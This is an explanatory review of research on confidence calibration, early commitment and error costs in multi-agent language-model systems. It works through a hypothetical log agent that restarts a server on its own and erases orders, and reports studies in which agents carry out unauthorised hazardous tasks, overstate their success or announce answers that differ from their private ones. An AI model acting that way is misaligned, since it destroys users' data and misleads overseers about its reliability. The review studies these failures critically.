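# Confidence, early commitment and error costs in multi-agent language model systems

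## What do confidence, commitment and error cost mean in a group of agents?

A language model agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal, by calling tools, sending messages or making moves, instead of answering once. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or outputs and produce a joint result. Developers build such systems to divide long jobs, explore several approaches to a problem at once, or have one model check another. Three things largely determine how well a group does. Confidence is the probability an agent assigns to being right. Commitment is settling on an answer or action. Error cost is the loss from acting on a wrong belief, compared with not acting.

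Suppose the database server of an online shop stops responding in time, and three agents look for the cause. The log agent reads the error messages, the metrics agent reads the graphs of memory, disk and network load, and the change agent goes through recent software updates. The log agent finishes first. It finds "out of memory" errors, concludes that a program is leaking memory, states a confidence of 85% and restarts the machine. If the diagnosis were right, the shop would be back within minutes. But an update had filled the disk, and customers' orders had piled up in memory because the server could not write them to disk. The restart erases those orders and leaves the disk full.

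The log agent is a proactive agent: it acted without being asked, and before the others had answered.

### Four arrangements and where each one commits

Researchers classify the designs differently. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists sequential, hierarchical, debate-based and group structures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid structures, and has no category for a pipeline. Four arrangements are enough to describe most systems.

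In the simplest arrangement, the agents work without seeing each other and a program counts their votes. Each agent commits alone, and the group commits when the votes are counted. If the log agent says "memory leak" and the other two say "full disk", the log agent's mistake is outvoted. This correction depends on the count, which some systems called "independent" lack. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the last step only joins the agents' outputs, without a vote or comparison, so a wrong diagnosis stays in the result alongside the right ones.

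In a debate, agents exchange answers over several rounds. Each agent commits publicly at the end of round one, before reading any other agent's argument, and the group commits after the last round. The log agent can still change its answer in round two, but by then the metrics agent and the change agent have read its first answer, "memory leak".

In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next. Suppose the log agent diagnoses the fault, a second agent plans the repair and a third carries it out. Every handover is a commitment, and the agent that restarts the machine may never have seen a log file. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes pipelines in trading systems as having low latency but no error correction.

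The remaining design puts a coordinator, often called an orchestrator, over a set of workers. According to *InconLens* (2026), the orchestrator breaks the request into intermediate goals, assigns them to specialised workers, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, revise or stop. It therefore commits when it accepts a worker's report and, less obviously, when it splits up the task. For example, an orchestrator that asks a worker "which program is leaking memory?" has already dropped the disk from the investigation.

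Performance depends heavily on how the agents are arranged. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Compared with a single agent, the results ranged from 80.8% better (financial analysis under an orchestrator) to 70.0% worse (planning in Minecraft with independent agents). They put the coordination overhead relative to one agent at 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate and 285% for an orchestrator, which is one reason to want an early answer.

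None of the four saves the orders if the log agent has its own restart permission, because it acts before any vote, second round or report to an orchestrator.

### Calibration and discrimination

A stated confidence of "85%" is one of several signals of confidence that a language model gives. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals can differ, and a model may be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Other agents usually receive only the text, so the stated confidence is the number that matters in a group.

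That number can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, and an agent can do well on either one without the other. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

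Suppose the log agent and the metrics agent have each diagnosed the same ten earlier faults and got the same seven right. They are then equally accurate on those faults.

| Earlier fault | Diagnosis (both agents) | Metrics agent's confidence | Log agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
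| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

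With ten bins of equal width, the metrics agent's answers fall into two. It was right four times out of five at 0.80 confidence and three times out of five at 0.60, so its accuracy matches its confidence in both bins and its ECE is zero. The log agent was right six times out of six at 0.95, a gap of 0.05, but only once out of four at 0.85, a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.27.

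AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It equals $\Pr(s^+ > s^-)$, where $s^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, with a tie counting as half a win, and a coin flip gives 0.5. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. With the metrics agent's confidences, you win 8 and tie 10, for an AUROC of 13/21, or 0.62. With the log agent's, you win 18 and tie 3, which gives 19.5/21, or 0.93.

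So the agent whose stated confidence matches its accuracy is poor at telling its good diagnoses from its bad ones, while the agent that overstates its confidence is very good at it. A group that simply follows the higher number can choose the diagnosis that is less likely to be right. In the incident at the shop, the log agent stated 85% confidence, a level at which its record shows it is right one time in four. The group would have chosen that diagnosis over one the metrics agent gave at 80%, even though the metrics agent is right four times in five at that level.

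The Brier score takes in both properties. For outcomes $y_i$ of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and confidences $\hat{p}_i$, it is the mean squared error, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The metrics agent scores 0.20 and the log agent 0.22. An agent that said 0.70 every time would score 0.21, so the log agent's overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of its better ranking. The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 rather than from 0 to 1 like the form above.

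Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that an agent can push ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, even though its confidence then doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. AUROC measures that separation, but it doesn't change if an agent inflates all its confidences by the same amount. A reader therefore learns little from a single figure for how good an agent's confidence is.

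Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Relabelling the log agent's 0.95 as 1.00 and its 0.85 as 0.25 reduces its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.075 without changing its AUROC. Ten cases are far too few to do this in practice. No relabelling that keeps the order of the metrics agent's two numbers would raise its AUROC.

Real agents show the same split. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined groups of agents running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. The agents' stated confidence averaged 79%, but their accuracy was 52%. Their AUROC was 0.72 and their ECE was 0.278. On problems not used to fit it, relabelling reduced the ECE to 0.008 and left the AUROC at 0.72.

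Knowing each member's confidence is also not enough to work out the group's. If the metrics agent and the change agent both say "full disk" at 80%, and their evidence is independent, the chance that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), about 94%. If both have looked at the same misleading graph, the second opinion adds almost nothing. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) used this kind of calculation in two-agent debates on five benchmarks and found that it was overconfident because the agents' signals overlap.

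### Three levels of commitment

"The log agent committed to a memory leak" could mean that the agent had stopped revising its diagnosis, that it had told the other agents, or that it had restarted the server. These are different events, and they can happen far apart in time.

A model often settles on an action early in its reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid world drawn in text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move stays the same for the rest of the reasoning. The median decision reached that point 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions, the model also stated a commitment explicitly in its written reasoning. Its preference had stabilised before that statement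 in 99.87% of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

However, this definition can only be applied in hindsight. The preferred move switched six times on average before it settled, and an observer partway through the reasoning cannot know which switch is the last. The study also covered only one model and one 9 × 9 map.

Settling early is not always a mistake. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use the term "premature commitment" only when settling early prevents a useful revision. The log agent's diagnosis fits this definition because the graph of the full disk was available and would have changed the answer. It is hard to tell premature commitment from harmless early settling by looking at a model's internal states. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and measured how similar its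 internal states were across runs at the fourth step. Runs with more similar states varied less in their behaviour (a correlation of −0.35), though much of this was because they had retrieved the same text. Similarity scores for questions the model mostly got right overlapped with scores for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, so the measure could not show whether an agent had settled on the right answer.

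An agent's public statement does not always repeat its private answer. In the groups that Jiang and colleagues studied, every agent first records an answer and a confidence on a private form, and the most confident agent then writes a message to all. In 20.4% of 9,436 usable cases, the message gave a different answer from the form. On balance, these changes lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the mathematics problems but raised it by between 0.9 and 12.2 points in three other combinations of model and subject. So a group may choose a speaker for its confidence in one answer and then receive a different one. The speaker can withdraw a public answer later, but by then the others have read it and may have built on it.

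An action that is hard to reverse leaves even less room for correction. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the examples of deleting a database record, submitting a form and triggering a payment, and notes that taking such an action early in a long task also limits which corrections are possible later. If the log agent had only announced "memory leak, 85%", the metrics agent could have answered with the disk graph, and the orders would still have been in memory.

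### Why accuracy does not separate the careful from the rash

Suppose a correct restart saves the shop one hour of outage compared with waiting for the on-call engineer, and a wrong restart loses it five hours to reconstructing lost orders. Passing the fault to the engineer (deferral) counts as zero. An agent that restarts the machine after each of the ten diagnoses in the table gains seven hours and loses fifteen, a net loss of eight. If the log agent restarts only when it reports 0.95 confidence and defers the other four faults, it gains six hours. Its diagnoses are 70% accurate in both cases.

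With these gains and losses, restarting breaks even at an accuracy of five in six, or 83%. An agent that takes its own stated confidence at face value therefore restarts only when that confidence is at least 83%. The metrics agent's confidence is never that high, so it always defers and ends at zero. The log agent's confidence is always at least 85%, so it restarts all ten times and loses eight hours overall, even though it is the agent whose confidence could have picked out the six safe restarts. Good discrimination makes it possible to act selectively, but an agent that applies the break-even threshold to its own confidence also needs calibration to act in the right cases.

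Caution is not always the better policy. If a wrong restart wastes only six minutes, restarting every time gains 6.7 hours, compared with six hours for the selective policy.

Published evaluations mostly omit these differences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. Evaluations of agents often omit even more, because graders check only the end state. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a database test in the benchmark suite AgentBench that compares the final table with a reference copy, so an agent that correctly guessed a missing record number scores the same as one that looked it up. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one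 that leaks a user's credit card number.

A completion score can hide how often a model acts when it should stop. In their own trial, they gave seven models 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server operations. Of these, 120 were hazardous because a necessary input, check or authorisation was missing, and the other 24 were safe to carry out. Without any instructions about pausing, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 91.7% of the safe tasks and stopped at 50.8% of the hazardous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 45.8% and stopped at 80.0%. The safe-task figures are rough because there were only 24 such tasks, but Llama did better on those and Gemini did better on the hazardous ones. Which model is the better choice for a database server therefore depends on how much harm a wrong restart would do.

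## How well do agents know when they are right?

The break-even rule for restarting the server assumes that a stated 83% means about 83% accuracy. That assumption usually fails on long tasks, even for an agent working alone. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had language models predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks they would pass above tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, though the Claude models were an exception. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that confidence scores from three prompting methods have some value for ranking but should not be read as probabilities until they are recalibrated.

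### Estimates before, during and after the work

The gap is easier to measure in software engineering, because tests can determine whether an agent completed a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. These models were among the strongest available at the turn of 2026, and all three have since had successors.

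For each attempt, a second agent running the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the repository. During the attempt, it read the record after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. Each time, it could read files but not run the tests. Because the estimator was a fresh copy of the model, its estimates may differ from those the working agent would have given about its own unfinished work.

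After the work, the agents' estimates of their chance of success averaged 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. Gemini had the widest gap between estimated and actual success, as it succeeded in only 22% of attempts. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and conditions, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

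The table shows the overestimate (mean estimate minus share of tasks solved, in percentage points) and the AUROC. The "bug hunt" columns are for a variant of the final review, described below.

| Model | Overestimate before | Overestimate after | Overestimate, bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
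| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later estimates could draw on the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the code looks and away from how hard the task is. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimator first gave a 45% chance of success because it could not confirm the exact name of a setting the fix depended on. After reading a tidy patch that turned out to fail, it gave 82%.

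That is an illustration, not a test, and the statistical evidence is thin. With as few as 22 successes per model, the 95% intervals are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for Claude before the work, 0.42 to 0.67 after), and none of the three differences is significant on its own. Better ranking also didn't mean better calibration. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

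In the bug hunt, the prompt told the reviewer to look for flaws in the patch before estimating, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. This cut the overestimate by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a patch that added one line to a library catalogue's search failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

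For GPT, however, the improvement came only from lower estimates overall. They fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the separation between successes and failures was no better than before. Ordinary recalibration of the standard review reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed attempts than on successful ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), which suggests that these reviewers found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

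An agent's growing doubt during a task can be as uninformative as steady confidence. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But the averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other throughout, so stopping attempts when the estimate dropped would have ended those that would succeed and those that would fail at nearly the same rate.

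Overconfidence can also get worse as a task goes on. Barkan and colleagues found this in several frontier models on multi-step tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models for up to 50 steps and found overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Averaging over all stages hid it. A single calibration figure for a long task can therefore look acceptable while the agent is badly overconfident at the point where it acts.

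### Early confidence and the final outcome

To commit early, an agent needs a signal that predicts the outcome before the work is finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal in web research. The study ran five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) on two sets of hard-to-find web questions, one English and one Chinese, and on expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried each question eight times with up to 80 tool calls, and reported its confidence at every step.

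Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. Part of this gap is probably due to how confidence was measured. At each step, the agents estimated how likely that step was to retrieve useful information, and a search can be useful even if the attempt fails.

Li and colleagues' result on discrimination is firmer. Halfway through, stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.60, and none of the signals computed from token probabilities did better. Every signal was still below 0.70 when 90% of the way through, but at the end the AUROC of stated confidence jumped to 0.85. They also asked one of the models directly for the probability of a correct final answer, in two different ways, and saw the same late jump.

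The likely reason is that agents change direction. On the English web questions, agents explicitly switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, and averaged 8.5 switches per attempt. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, at a confidence of 70% and then 65%, and dropped that line. It then tried Nobel laureates' schools at 60%, combined the clues at 55%, and only then found the right man. Its early confidence ratings applied to searches that did not contribute to the answer.

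If switching is the cause, confidence should become informative after the last switch, and it does. On hard questions, GLM-4.7's AUROC was 0.49 one step before the last switch and 0.74 five steps after it. AUROC rose similarly on easy and medium questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the rise. But a switch can be identified as the last only once the run is over, so this pattern, like Okcu and colleagues' measure of commitment, is useful only in hindsight.

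Halfway through an attempt, an agent's confidence has almost no practical value for making a decision. Flagging every attempt with a confidence below 90% would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged attempts would fail, compared with 62% of all attempts. At the end, the same threshold catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts fail. Anyone who commits at halfway therefore needs another reason, such as an error that would do little harm or a deadline that makes waiting worse.

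Li and colleagues found that agents were more accurate when they finished an attempt and started again if their final confidence was low than when they had to stop and rethink whenever their confidence dropped midway. This was true on all three benchmarks and with both models they tried, for a similar number of steps. But restarting depends on the first attempt having no lasting effects, which is the case for a web search but not when the log agent has already erased a server's memory.

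Early confidence may predict success better in coding than in other tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models reached an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at halfway. Li and colleagues argue that commands change files, which makes it harder to abandon an approach, and their agents did switch less often there. Kaddour and colleagues' coding results don't fit this well, since their estimators scored only 0.51 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude at halfway. The tasks, models and estimator all differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. The log agent's diagnosis is arguably closer to web research than to coding, because reading a log changes nothing and is easy to abandon.

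An agent's behaviour can be a better early warning than its stated confidence. In a small trial on the English web questions, Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, check GLM-4.7's attempts for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the attempts, this signal had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

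Even reliable confidence in each step is not enough to calculate the probability that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in every step of a ten-step task and gets each step right in 90% of runs. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in $0.9^{10}$ of the runs, or about 35%. If the errors always fall in the same runs, the figure is 90%. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps of real runs are linked, so a system can't just multiply the step confidences.

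### Confidence in games with hidden information

In coding and research tasks, researchers learn the truth only at the end. In a game with hidden roles or pieces, the software stores this information throughout, so researchers can check a belief when an agent states it. The other players also have reasons to conceal what they know.

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) had language model agents play the party game Mafia, in which a hidden minority knows its own members and the others must identify them through discussion and votes. After every public message, the researchers privately asked the living agents about the other players' roles. They put these questions to copies of the agents' conversations so that the game was not affected. In a batch of 30 seven-player games with a DeepSeek model, the players outside the Mafia made 722 role guesses with at least 80% confidence.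 Their confidence in these guesses averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% were right. In a second DeepSeek batch, confidence in such guesses averaged 85.6%, and 57.7% were right. In a batch with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the figures were 86.5% and 49.0%.

In the opening round of the main batch, when the agents had no evidence, 91.6% of their answers were "unknown". They were overconfident when they did name a role.

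A single private answer is also a noisy measurement. Karpov and colleagues froze nine game states and asked for a ranking of suspects five times at each. The top suspect differed in 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same state. All the disagreements were in the introductions and night phases. There were none in the three states from discussions and votes, but three states are too few to establish that later answers are stable.

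Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested agents' beliefs at the moment they acted. In his chess variant, each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and loses if the opponent captures the royal piece. On every turn, the agent chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was. Other models did better on much smaller samples: GPT-5 mini was right on 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash on 7 of 24 (4 of 10 with a larger token budget) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 of 8.

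The figure of 1 in 62 calls for caution for three reasons. Captures are a biased sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the royal one. The royal piece's location was also close to unpredictable. Even a tracker that Joshi built with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably do better than giving each of the opponent's pieces equal probability. Joshi also notes that another benchmark had ranked Flash-Lite's stated confidence the worst of fifteen models.

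Flash-Lite's confidence was still unjustified, because an agent with no useful evidence should spread its probability evenly. Its probabilities were significantly worse than a uniform guess even when Joshi scored them on all turns after secret transfers became possible, and not only on captures.

### Calibrating on the whole run

One repair leaves the agent alone and has a separate program estimate its chance of success from the record of the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The features cover how these probabilities change between steps, how much they fluctuate within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic model turns the feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a confidence:

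$$C = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the program learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from past runs with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues chose a model this simple because labelled runs are expensive, and larger networks did worse when trained on only a few hundred of them.

The tests covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares stated confidence with the version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful features, on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam.

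| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The largest drop in ECE, from 0.656 to 0.031, is the least useful for choosing when to act. The AUROC on that benchmark barely moved, so the calibrator mostly learned that the agent is usually wrong there. On GPQA, a standard one-parameter rescaling of the last step's token probabilities already brought the ECE down to 0.139. Using the whole run improved the ranking there, since the rescaled signal had an AUROC of only 0.61. The remaining error of 0.031 is also hard to take literally, because Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge correctness, and it agreed with human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases they checked.

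The calibrator also has to match the task. One trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. A general calibrator trained on seven datasets transferred better. On GAIA, a benchmark of tool-using tasks that Zhang and colleagues had held out, it had an ECE of 0.118, against 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. Its AUROC was lower, however (0.647 against 0.686).

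The method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. It also uses the last step of the run, so these results don't show whether it could support a decision halfway through.

### Training on task outcomes

The other repair changes the agent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times and states a confidence $c$ at every step. Once an attempt has ended in success ($Y = 1$) or failure ($Y = 0$), each of its steps earns a reward based on the Brier score:

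$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

If the true probability of success at that point is $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$. The agent's stated confidence $c$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = p$, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. This method scores confidence against the eventual outcome of the attempt, whereas earlier methods scored confidence in the current step or answer.

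Hathidara first trained the confidence estimate on recorded attempts in two text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training raised the AUROC from near chance (0.46–0.58) to 0.68–0.85, and steps in the most confident tenth were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. But a predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, beating the trained confidence in both text games. After he removed the effect of these two factors, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81, so it contained information beyond them.

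He then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement again came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The more useful gain was in the first three steps, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of those steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still solved about 20% of its tasks, so improving the confidence estimates did not reduce its performance.

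Hathidara then tested whether the agent had learned which tasks are hard for it or how to tell when a particular attempt is going wrong. Either ability could help it rank its confidences well. When he compared successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training did not detectably improve the ranking. The gain came from recognising earlier which tasks the agent would fail. A log agent trained this way might learn to hand over every fault that involves a full disk, but it would be no better at noticing when a particular diagnosis is wrong.

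Results were more hopeful in TextWorld, where live training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task by 0.27 in AUROC at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, though the advantage vanished over the whole attempt. Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved slightly in ALFWorld, from 0.70 to 0.73. Hathidara did not test the method on a frontier model.

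## Do agents commit when their confidence says they should?

Under the restart rule for the shop's server, the log agent estimates its chance of being right and restarts the machine only if that chance is at least 83%. An agent can estimate that chance accurately and still fail to act on it. In experiments from 2026, some agents committed to answers they rated about 50% likely to be right, and others held back when they had proof. The evidence comes from a grid world, question sets, market data and games, not from agents in real use.

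### Acting against a known fact

Okcu and colleagues saw the gap between an agent's answers and its actions most directly in a grid world, where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. In three decisions it chose a direction blocked by a wall, although when asked separately, it correctly answered each time that there was a wall. These failures were hand-picked, so they show only that this can happen, and the separate question may have drawn out a fact that the agent did not use when it chose its move.

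To measure the problem over all 3,194 decisions, they defined a belief-action gap. A small classifier reads the agent's internal activations and estimates a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$ of the game: where the agent is, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. A second model infers from the agent's choices how much it values each state, which gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The gap $R$ is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief:

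$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[Q(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[Q(s,a)]$$

They compare it with the value of perfect information, $I$, which is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\bigr] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[Q(s,a')]$$

In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Under the same belief, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, and knowing its exact position would raise the agent's expected value to 5.34. The agent would therefore gain slightly more from following its own belief ($R = 3.95 - 2.47 = 1.48$) than from then learning its position ($I = 5.34 - 3.95 = 1.39$).

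In the actual runs, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 with reasoning, and the classifier's estimate of the state became less certain. Reasoning therefore brought the action closer to the belief without making the belief more precise. The sizes of the gaps are hard to interpret because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the narrower gap may reflect the better fit.

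The agent usually settles on a move about halfway through its reasoning. When forced to choose before it finished reasoning, it gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same in text before the agent first named a candidate move, so the agent was not just repeating a move it had already written.

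In the half of its reasoning that came after its preference settled, the agent described the map less and worked on the route more. The share of sentences describing the map fell from 68% to 29%, while the share spent working on the route rose from 25% to 45%. Both changes were larger than ordinary progress through the text would explain. It is unclear whether the agent was also checking its choice, because the automatic labels for checking were right only about a third of the time.

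Okcu and colleagues found that when an agent changed its preferred move, it rarely became more or less accurate about its surroundings. They asked it six questions about those surroundings throughout its reasoning and compared the answers before and after 682 changes of preferred move. At least one answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of these changes (2.1%). The agent dropped an optimal move for a worse one in 161 changes, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those. The questions covered nearby walls, the key and the door but not the route, so the answers could not reveal a planning error.

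Settled preferences were also easy to overturn, even though the agent's own reasoning would not have changed them. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct to its reasoning, the agent always switched if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

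### Settled on the wrong answer

A developer might still want to know when an agent has settled, for instance to stop paying for further searches. One candidate signal is the similarity of internal states across repeated runs. To calculate it, Mehta and Datta took the vector of activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at the end of step four in each run $i$ and averaged the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) over all pairs of the $n$ runs:

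$$\mathrm{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$$

With ten runs there are 45 pairs. A high average does not show any single run making up its mind.

The link between similar states and stable behaviour (measured by how much the number of steps varied) also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium. But in the original model, Llama-3.1-70B, it came entirely from the easy questions. The correlation was −0.57 on those and −0.02 on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

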